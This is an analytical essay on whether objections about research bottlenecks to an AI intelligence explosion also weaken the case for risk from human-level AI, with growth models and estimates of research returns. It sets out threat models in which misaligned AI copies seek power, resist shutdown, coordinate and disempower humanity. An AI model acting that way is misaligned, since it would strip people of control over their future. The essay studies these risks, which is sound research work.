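# Do research-bottleneck objections to an intelligence explosion also count against risk from human-level AI?

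## What is the disagreement about?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that do AI research speed up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine than they can, and that machine could design a better one still. Many of the best-known warnings about AI begin with this argument. Critics answer that good ideas get harder to find, that experiments need scarce computing power, and that factories and power stations take years to build. These are the research-bottleneck objections, and some critics conclude from them that the whole case for catastrophic risk from AI is weak. Defenders of that case reply that it doesn't depend on an explosion, because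 AI about as capable as a skilled person would be dangerous enough if a great many copies of it pursued the wrong goals.

In this debate, human-level AI is AI that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do, but not vastly more. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive abilities. Either kind is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would oppose. The catastrophe at issue is disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Humanity would lose that ability if it went extinct or if it survived on terms that AI systems set. Compute means computing hardware and the operations it performs. Developers use training compute to build a model and inference compute to run it.

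### How strong a claim is an explosion?

Researchers use the phrase "intelligence explosion" for claims of very different strength. The definition above follows Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by academics and by researchers at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan and colleagues think an explosion is possible but has not begun. By May 2026, AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from low single digits in January 2025. In March 2026, AI was carrying out 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with people supervising only at a high level; by August, it was carrying out 26%. The resulting productivity gains still fall short of the level that would trigger an explosion, though Chan and colleagues expect the gap to keep narrowing.

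David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against a more ambitious claim, the singularity hypothesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) divides it into three parts: a quantity (the general intelligence of self-improving AI), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a break in human history at the end of that growth. Each part is demanding. Accelerating growth usually means hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The growth also has to last until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

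Refuting the singularity hypothesis would not rule out an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term. Suppose AI research made ten years of progress in ten months and then stalled, leaving systems somewhat better than the best human experts. That would meet their definition but fall far short of the singularity hypothesis. Such a burst of progress could be enough to catch governments unprepared.

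### The argument from an explosion

Thorstad credits the best-known argument for existential risk from AI to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Thorstad reconstructs it, the argument begins with the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI will quickly become superintelligent. Bostrom thinks this would most probably take minutes, hours or days, or else months or years. At that pace, the argument continues, a single project is likely to get so far ahead that no rival can catch it. Its AI would then have what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers" and could form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

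The argument uses two further theses to predict what such an AI would do with its position. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have goals that people would endorse. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help achieve very different final goals. An AI with some arbitrary goal would then have reason to take control away from people even if it bore them no ill will. The argument's conclusion is that people may soon face existential catastrophe unless they take significant corrective measures.

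This argument relies on the speed of the intelligence explosion to explain why only one contender emerges, and on the level of intelligence reached to explain why nobody can resist the winner. Without an explosion, the argument loses both explanations, which is why Thorstad regards doubt about the singularity hypothesis as an under-appreciated way to resist the conclusion. But evidence about research productivity or chip factories has no bearing on the two theses about goals, since neither involves a growth rate.

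### The argument without an explosion

People argued that AI could pose an existential risk without an intelligence explosion well before Thorstad's paper. In the LessWrong post *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, AlexMennen (2017) distinguished two thresholds. AI sets off an explosion once it is sufficiently better than people at designing AI, and it gains a decisive advantage over humanity once it is sufficiently better than people at getting its way in the world. Nobody knows which threshold AI would reach first, because tasks that people find equally hard can differ enormously in difficulty for machines. AI research might be one of the harder ones.

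The same post acknowledges that the case for risk is weaker without an intelligence explosion. AI would exceed human abilities by a smaller margin, so its attempts to gain power would fail more often and efforts to contain it would succeed more often. The danger would be easier to see coming. Many AIs, rather than one, would probably end up with an advantage over people.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could be dangerous because of their number. He described what he called the "standard" argument, which relies on superintelligence, then assumed instead that AI has only roughly human abilities. Training such a system would take far more compute than running one copy, so he estimated that the compute used for training could afterward run several hundred million copies for a year. He compared this to a huge and growing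 population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization through the internet alone. He assumed, rather than argued, that the AIs would have this aim and coordinate in pursuing it, and asked what would follow.

The missing discussion of motive is the heart of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith considers AI that plans, that understands how power works, and that outperforms the best humans at some tasks which confer power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. He argues, in six premises of his own, that by 2070:

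- building such systems will become feasible;
- there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them;
- it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do and are still attractive to deploy;
- some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, above a trillion dollars' worth in total;
- this will scale up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity;
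- and that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

He put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

Carlsmith also separates five things that people tend to conflate when they talk about AI "taking off". Progress can be fast, discontinuous (much faster than past trends would suggest), or concentrated (one actor ends up far ahead). It can also involve an intelligence explosion, driven by feedback from AI into AI research, or recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense, where one particular system keeps upgrading itself. Any of these can occur without some of the others. For example, progress might be fast because of a sudden increase in hardware, with no feedback loop. Carlsmith thinks each could make an important difference, but "serious risks can arise without them, too", and his argument assumes none of the five.

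The six steps below combine Karnofsky's numbers and Carlsmith's account of motive into a single argument about human-level AI. Neither writer sets out the steps in this form.

1. Capability: developers build human-level AI.
2. Numbers: very many copies of it run at once.
3. Motive: many of the copies are misaligned and seek power.
4. Coordination: those copies act together.
5. Power: acting together, they could disempower humanity.
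6. Response: people fail to stop them in time.

Each of the six premises assumes that the earlier ones hold, and if all six are true, humanity loses control of its future. None of them refers to acceleration, superintelligence or a single dominant system. The research-bottleneck objections could still apply, because obstacles that slow AI research might also delay human-level AI, limit the number of copies, or give people more time to respond. An objection can substantially weaken the argument without refuting any premise. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all six would be about 26%, and halving the probability of any one premise would reduce that to about 13%. The objections therefore have to be assessed against each premise separately.

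Carlsmith's argument requires systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks, though they may be poor at others. The composite requires human-level AI to be competent at the full range of tasks, but it need not beat the best people at any of them, because its danger comes from the number of systems.

### What Thorstad concludes

Thorstad does not say that refuting the intelligence explosion refutes AI risk. He names Carlsmith among those who have tried to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, and he says that if the hypothesis is improbable, as he believes, such efforts are "in general to be commended". But he claims they face three hurdles that the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument did not.

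One hurdle is showing that AI could form a singleton, meaning that it gains sole dominance. This is harder to show if powerful AI emerges slowly, because other projects have time to compete for power and humanity has time to learn and react.

Another disagreement concerns the scale of the harm. AI without cognitive superpowers has to rely on more mundane means, and Thorstad lists the ones in Carlsmith's report: hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to destructive weapons. He argues that financial disasters and misfired weapons would be terrible but would not end humanity's prospects. He notes growing agreement that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts such a catastrophe from less radically powerful AI should explain in detail how it would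 happen, and he does not think Carlsmith has done so.

Finally, the case for doing safety research now must show that the threat is urgent. If the threat is far off, research done now may address the wrong technology, just as safety methods for the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades might be useless for today's neural networks. Later generations would also know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

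Some of these hurdles are harder than others for the argument from human-level AI, which does not need a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Cold Takes responds to the idea that rival AIs would balance one another by arguing that if AIs share aims that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate, what matters is their total number and resources compared with humanity's. This raises a different hurdle, since someone now has to explain why copies working for rival companies and governments would cooperate with each other. But the demand to show how ordinary abilities add up to an existential catastrophe directly challenges the premise about power, whatever one believes about growth rates.

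Thorstad's point about urgency applies only "insofar as" the threat is distant, and human-level AI could be near even without an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate all of it in that time. If they are right, the case for urgency is considerably stronger in late 2026 than it looked when Thorstad wrote.

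### Critics who treat the explosion as the foundation

El Louadi (2025) draws the boundary differently from Thorstad. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, he calls the intelligence explosion the "foundational premise" of the existential-risk thesis. He was answering two prominent warnings from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he reads both as describing a single chain from explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. On that reading, the catastrophe does not happen if an early step fails. He found "exactly zero instances" of the sustained self-improvement that Good described, and he added that human researchers had conceived every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025.

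This may be a fair answer to those two works, but it goes too far as a verdict on AI risk in general. The argument from human-level AI does not depend on an intelligence explosion, which is the step El Louadi is most confident of refuting. His evidence is also dated. Nobody has yet observed a full explosion, so the count of zero stands, but the broader picture of AI progress as something humans do to passive models no longer matches what the leading companies report about their own research. El Louadi does have other objections that would apply without an explosion. He denies that current systems show strategic awareness, and he says that measured failures of alignment have fallen year after year. Those claims are about capability and motive, so they have to be judged on evidence about how AI systems behave, and showing that research has diminishing returns would not support them.

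### Have the defenders changed their story?

Thorstad has since complained that the position he attacked keeps changing. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he described two kinds of response to his paper. He has some sympathy for the first, which is that around 2020 and 2021 people came to see the singularity hypothesis as a very strong claim with little support, while other arguments for concern, backed by better data, were improving. He dislikes the second, which amounts to "we never said that". Its proponents defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, on which AI will improve but not necessarily at an accelerating rate, and will reach general intelligence but not necessarily surpass people by orders of magnitude. Thorstad doesn't mind people defending that claim, but he objects to their presenting it as what was meant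 all along, because he thinks it is a different claim that needs a separate discussion.

He named nobody, but *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, draws the sort of distinction he has in mind. It separates weak and strong versions of the hypothesis and argues that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. It still supports the strong version, with evidence and a mathematical model. The speaker in an academic talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, takes a position in between, holding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's capabilities quickly and in ways that matter for safety.

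The historical record is mixed on whether defenders retreated. Carlsmith concedes some drift in places, but says that he and many people he knows have had the same basic worry throughout, that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, with the wrong objectives, might have reason to disempower us. His report and the 2017 LessWrong post both predate Thorstad's paper, so they can hardly be attempts to avoid its objections. Even where someone has retreated, the new claim may still be true. Thorstad is right to insist on discussing that claim separately, and a critic who refutes the strong hypothesis still needs to have that discussion.

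In the same Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad argued that some people who say they can do without the singularity still end up relying on it. Many of them believe that existential risk is perhaps 10% or 20% this century and will fall by four or five orders of magnitude if humanity survives. They need the risk to fall because at a steady 20% per century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries, and surviving this one would add comparatively little future. Asked why the risk should fall so far, Thorstad says, they answer that AI will become clever enough to manage every other danger, and he sees no way for AI to become that capable without a singularity. This is a good objection to one argument for putting AI risk ahead of other causes. It doesn't affect the six premises, because none of them depends on how long humanity would last if the catastrophe did not happen.

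### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from treating three different claims as one: that there will be no intelligence explosion, that there will never be superintelligence, and that there will be no human-level AI.

Denying an intelligence explosion is a claim about pace, so it is compatible with superintelligence arriving gradually. Thorstad observes that a quantity doubling every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty years, which he considers too slow for what most authors mean by an explosion. That much growth would still fit well within a working life. He doubts that intelligence will grow so steadily, but that is a separate argument.

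Anyone who claims that superintelligence will never exist is claiming that AI capabilities have a ceiling, and slow progress is not evidence of one. A ceiling just above human level would defeat the argument for risk from an intelligence explosion, but it would not affect the argument for risk from human-level AI, which already assumes AI capabilities close to that ceiling.

Only denying human-level AI would remove the premise about capability, and Thorstad does not deny it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the general intelligence of AI may meaningfully approach that of humans, and leaves it to others to argue otherwise. Even denying human-level AI might not be enough to answer Carlsmith. His argument could hold if AI never matched people in general but outperformed the best of them at the few tasks that confer power.

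## Would diminishing returns to research stop an intelligence explosion?

Researchers in most fields make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares them to people fishing in a deep pond without throwing anything back. They first catch the fish that live in the shallows and bite readily, and each later catch takes longer because the remaining fish are deeper and shrewder. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

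The example closest to AI is the computer chip, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined in a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept to that pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took about eighteen times as much research effort to do so as at the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Bloom and colleagues' estimate that overall research effort, not just in single industries, grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015.

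Thorstad argues that handing research over to AI would not prevent diminishing returns, because they are "a feature of problems, not agents". He grants that AI would have one advantage, since part of the difficulty for humans is keeping up with a growing stock of knowledge, which machines do well. But AI researchers would still start after the easiest discoveries had been made, and even a slow decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. He allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", but argues that they do threaten research that has to improve AI by many orders of magnitude.

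Most people who expect an intelligence explosion accept that ideas get harder to find and include this in their models. They disagree with Thorstad about whether the number of AI researchers could grow fast enough to make up for it.

### A model of research

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

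dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI it usually means the quality of the software, such as how much useful work an AI system does per unit of compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- L is the amount of research labor.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
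- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more each advance slows the next one.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or percentage improvement per year, as δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is 1, the growth rate halves every time technology doubles. Human institutions have avoided that slowdown by hiring more researchers. For growth to stay steady, the gain from extra researchers must exactly cancel the loss from ideas getting harder to find, so λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A.

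### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose AI can do all of the research. Better software then does more than improve the product, because it also enlarges the workforce. If a developer has a fixed amount of compute, C, and doubles the efficiency of its AI, it can run twice as many AI researchers. Labor is therefore L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

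Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Growth therefore accelerates exactly when r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, is above 1.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β. This exponent is above, at or below 1 whenever λ/β is, and the two are equal when β is 1. In his model, growth is therefore exponential if λ/β is exactly 1, and hyperbolic if it is above 1, reaching infinity at a finite date. Below 1, growth is slower than exponential but does not stop. For example, if β is 1 and λ/β is one half, technology grows with the square of time, so the number of AI researchers would keep increasing even without an explosion.

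Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes the infinity would actually be reached. The equation would stop describing reality before then, just as an animal population stops growing exponentially when food runs out. He also points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion in the quantity of labor, with no individual AI becoming smarter. He regards this model as something of a lower bound, because an AI workforce could also try to raise its own intelligence.

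Falling research productivity cannot settle the question by itself, because in this model a field can have severe diminishing returns and still be well above the threshold. Moore's law is Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns. Under steady growth, r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, which is about four doublings, so r was about 5. This doesn't mean chips could set off an explosion on their own, since the research spending paid for equipment as well as people, and new chips need new factories.

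### Measuring r for AI software

Earlier defenses of the intelligence explosion had little evidence that research returns would stay high. Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this only by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person of the time, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and that one moment of high returns doesn't show that returns stay high. He says that advocates still need to provide strong evidence for sustained growth.

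In a 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each subfield, they took an existing estimate of how fast algorithms had been improving, measured by how much less computation was needed to reach the same performance. They used published papers to estimate the growth in research effort, then looked for the values of λ and β that best fit both trends. Chan and colleagues report that the analysis's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

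All three estimates are above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, runs from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Language models use techniques from computer vision, but the people who developed those techniques aren't counted. Widening the field to include them would add many papers unrelated to language models. An omission like this distorts r only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the counted research, and nobody knows whether it did. The measure of progress is also flawed, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each subfield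 and so assumed that progress had been constant.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several published estimates of r for software, whose central values all lie between 0.8 and 4. The lowest, 0.83 (interval 0.53 to 1.12), is for computer chess. This estimate deserves some weight because chess has better data on progress than most of AI, but chess is a much narrower problem than building a language model.

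These estimates are better evidence than the example of Turing. They make it hard to argue that diminishing returns would clearly prevent an explosion, but they don't establish that r is above 1.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

If r is above 1, how quickly would progress accelerate? Chan and colleagues work through an example, starting from the moment when AI has fully automated AI research. They average the central estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and therefore r of about 1.39. The calculation then goes as follows:

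1. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Because growth is 1.31 times as fast, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which makes the software 512 times better.
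4. At the recent pace, software improvements alone double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, so they use that as the length of the first doubling.
5. Adding up nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, gives 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), which is about 17 months.

At that point, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. Nine doublings at today's pace would take about 40 months, so AI would make a little under three and a half years of ordinary progress in 17 months. If the same pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take only about 19 months. The equation would therefore reach infinity less than two months after the pace had become ten times faster. The calculation must stop describing anything real somewhere around that point.

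The example is cautious in one respect. It starts from today's rate of progress, so it leaves out any jump when developers first replace a few thousand human researchers with far more AI systems. Such a jump could produce a burst of rapid progress even if r were below 1 and the growth rate then declined.

### How much can the calculation bear?

The historical estimates come from a period in which AI companies were rapidly increasing their compute, whereas compute would be roughly fixed in a software explosion. Some software improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when it is low. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have depended on growing compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look higher than it is. If a little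 more than a quarter of the measured software progress had depended on growing compute, an r of 1.39 would fall below 1, which would change the conclusion.

Correcting other omissions would raise the estimate. Most published values of r leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as further training on specific skills or better tools for the AI to use. Chan and colleagues list this among several reasons the true value might be higher. Nobody has shown that the upward and downward errors cancel out.

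The value of λ is harder to explain. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because a second team of researchers will at best add as much as the first and will probably duplicate some of its work. The average in the example is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers could help one another enough to produce this effect, but more likely the data can't separate λ from β. As Tadepalli notes, technology has no natural units, so historical growth rates show only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate sizes.

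The effect of lowering λ to 1 depends on what happens to β. If the ratio r = λ/β stays at 1.39, β falls to about 0.72, and the same calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17, but progress still accelerates. If β stays at 1.01, r falls to about 0.99 and progress does not accelerate. The first option fits the evidence better, because the data constrain the ratio but not the separate values. A forecast in months needs those values too, so the 17 months is better read as an illustration of how fast things could go.

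A value of r just above 1 wouldn't produce much of an explosion either. If r = 1.07, λ = 1 and the initial doubling time is again 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster only after about seven and a half years and 51 doublings. The software would by then have to be more than a quadrillion times as efficient, and it would almost certainly reach some limit first. Years of progress can fit into months only if r is comfortably above 1 or automation begins with a large jump.

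Finally, an intelligence explosion requires r to stay high. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, as software approaches the best that the hardware can do, and that nobody knows how far off this is. Thorstad uses world population to warn against extrapolation. In 1960, when population growth was accelerating, a well-known model projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Still, an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense needs r to stay high for much less time than the singularity hypothesis does. Their example requires a 512-fold improvement in software.

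### How many researchers can work at once?

Taken literally, the growth model implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard equation fails here. His example is a team of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's output in ten minutes, because they have to find a possible improvement, carry it out and test it before they can start on the next one.

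AI research has the same difficulty. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier steps, and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can plan another. A million AI researchers would also have to come up with different ideas, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Trammell doubts that today's systems would be good at this, because copies of an AI model would have the same biases even if each were as clever as Einstein. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other.

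Trammell instead proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing up and coordinating their work, which he calls parallelization technology. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents share a project. In the past, this technology improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit. If AI makes the number of researchers grow extremely quickly, parallelization technology could become the tighter limit.

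Trammell describes three possibilities. If methods of coordination improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds and r decides the outcome. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these is true. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to see when adding more agents stops helping.

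An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration in Trammell's model too, but an r above 1 is not enough for an explosion, which also depends on coordination. His objection applies most directly to the later stages of the 17-month example, in which the research workforce grows 512-fold. Organization would have to improve remarkably for each of those researchers to be as useful as each of the original ones.

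*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explores a simple version of the same idea, which it credits to Trammell. In this version, the growth rate of technology is θ · ln(S), where S is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. Each doubling of the workforce then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in Jones's equation it multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. If the workforce grows in proportion to the technology level A, the result is essentially an equation that Ord analyzes separately, dA/dt = A · log(A). Under that equation, A grows faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity at any finite date. A limit on parallel work can therefore rule out a mathematical singularity without preventing very rapid acceleration. This version is too optimistic in one respect, because it ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

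*Rebooting the Singularity*, the 2025 reply to Thorstad by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, uses the defense against diminishing returns described above, that better AI supplies more research labor, which can outweigh the increasing difficulty of the problems. It depends on a related default assumption, that the number of effective researchers rises in direct proportion to effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency). If labor instead grew as A^γ, with γ (gamma) less than 1, acceleration would require γ · r above 1. With γ at 0.7, for example, r would have to be above 1.43, which is higher than the average in the 17-month example.

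A critic objected that copies of one AI are not like a group of different people. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment in which a leading AI company makes exact copies of Ava, a talented researcher. The copies would all begin with the same ideas and training, but they could retrain and think of new things. Hiring ordinary engineers also has a drawback, because the company would hire the best ones first and later hires would be worse. He concluded that γ is close to 1. The critic thought this would hold for a couple of Avas, but that a whole company of them would share every blind spot. The critic's point seems right for very large numbers of copies, and it is close to Trammell's. It matters less early on, when there are plenty of separate problems to work on, and developers could make AI researchers more varied by training them differently.

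### Do exponential inputs buy only linear gains?

Thorstad also objects that even rapid growth in resources may produce only slow growth in intelligence. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modeling. In every case, the computing power used grew exponentially over time while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows this slowly compared with the resources behind it, exponential growth in intelligence would need resources to grow much faster than exponentially.

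If he is right, this could drastically change the model's results. Suppose better software only made each AI researcher cleverer, and each doubling of A added the same fixed amount to the available research labor. Ideas would still get harder to find by a constant factor with each doubling, so the growth rate would eventually fall for any β above zero, however large λ was.

But better software also lets developers run more copies of an AI system. If they double its efficiency, they can run twice as many, even if no copy is more intelligent. The assumption that labor is proportional to A is exact if A measures the efficiency of running AI. It is much less reliable if A measures the efficiency of training, as it does in most published estimates of r, because we then have to judge how many ordinary researchers a more intelligent one is equivalent to. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger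 against the singularity hypothesis, which is about intelligence itself, than against an explosion that begins with a growing number of competent researchers.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of roughly ten to one at any level of play. A steady rise in a player's rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites critics of his measures to propose others that show consistent exponential growth, and says nobody has yet offered a plausible one.

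One candidate measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then finds an AI system's time horizon, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. According to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, the time horizon of the best systems doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onward. Chan and colleagues count from 2024 and get a doubling time of about three months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about four months for tasks that AI can complete reliably, and notes that in March 2024 Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete tasks that take experts several months.

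This is a counterexample to the claim that no sensible measure of performance has grown exponentially. It doesn't show that intelligence has, since an AI that completes eight-hour tasks is not obviously 120 times as intelligent as one that completes four-minute tasks. But the length of the tasks that AI can finish is arguably more relevant to automating research than intelligence in the abstract. A bigger weakness is that the inputs were growing exponentially too. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons and extra compute for the rest. If that is right, holding compute fixed would lengthen the recent doubling time from a little over four months to about nine. Whether AI researchers could maintain even that pace as ideas got harder to find depends, again, on r.

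### Better researchers or more of them?

Tadepalli bases his model on the difference between having more researchers and having better ones. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A fixed number of human researchers do the tasks that AI cannot.

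An intelligence explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the work more and more efficiently, but still has to wait for humans to finish theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. AI does not need to take over every task, as long as the share that only humans can do shrinks quickly enough.

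To measure capability, Tadepalli combines the growth in METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, which gives an r of 3.45, well above the threshold. For efficiency, he estimates that AI's output per unit of compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on a logarithmic scale), while research staff at leading companies have been growing about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing the first logarithmic rate by the second gives an r of 1.07.

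The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and historical. His model also covers only AI replacing human thinking, and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

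Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so the outcome depends mainly on how fast developers can reduce the compute AI needs for the same work. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. AI companies probably have the figures that would narrow the range of estimates, because they know how much compute each of their models needs for the same work.

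## Would scarce compute or physical limits stop an intelligence explosion?

Even a huge AI workforce would have to wait for its experiments to finish. Thorstad bases another objection on such delays, starting from the general rule that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and researchers spend ten of them waiting for a computer. If AI does the other 90 hours of work instantly, the project still takes ten hours, so it is at most ten times faster. If AI does that work ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 hours, so it is only about five times faster.

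An AI researcher has an idea, writes the code, waits for time on the chips, runs the experiment and interprets the result. A promising method then goes into a training run, which can last three months or more. Replacing the researcher with an AI system speeds up only some of these steps. Thorstad argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement, so anyone who predicts a fast, sustained explosion has to assume that AI can overcome all the major ones.

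The arithmetic is correct, but it can still allow a lot of acceleration. A tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress in a year, which is enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. The slow part of the work can also shrink as AI learns to do more tasks, or as researchers find ways to avoid the slow ones. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) concludes that AI's effect on any field of research depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

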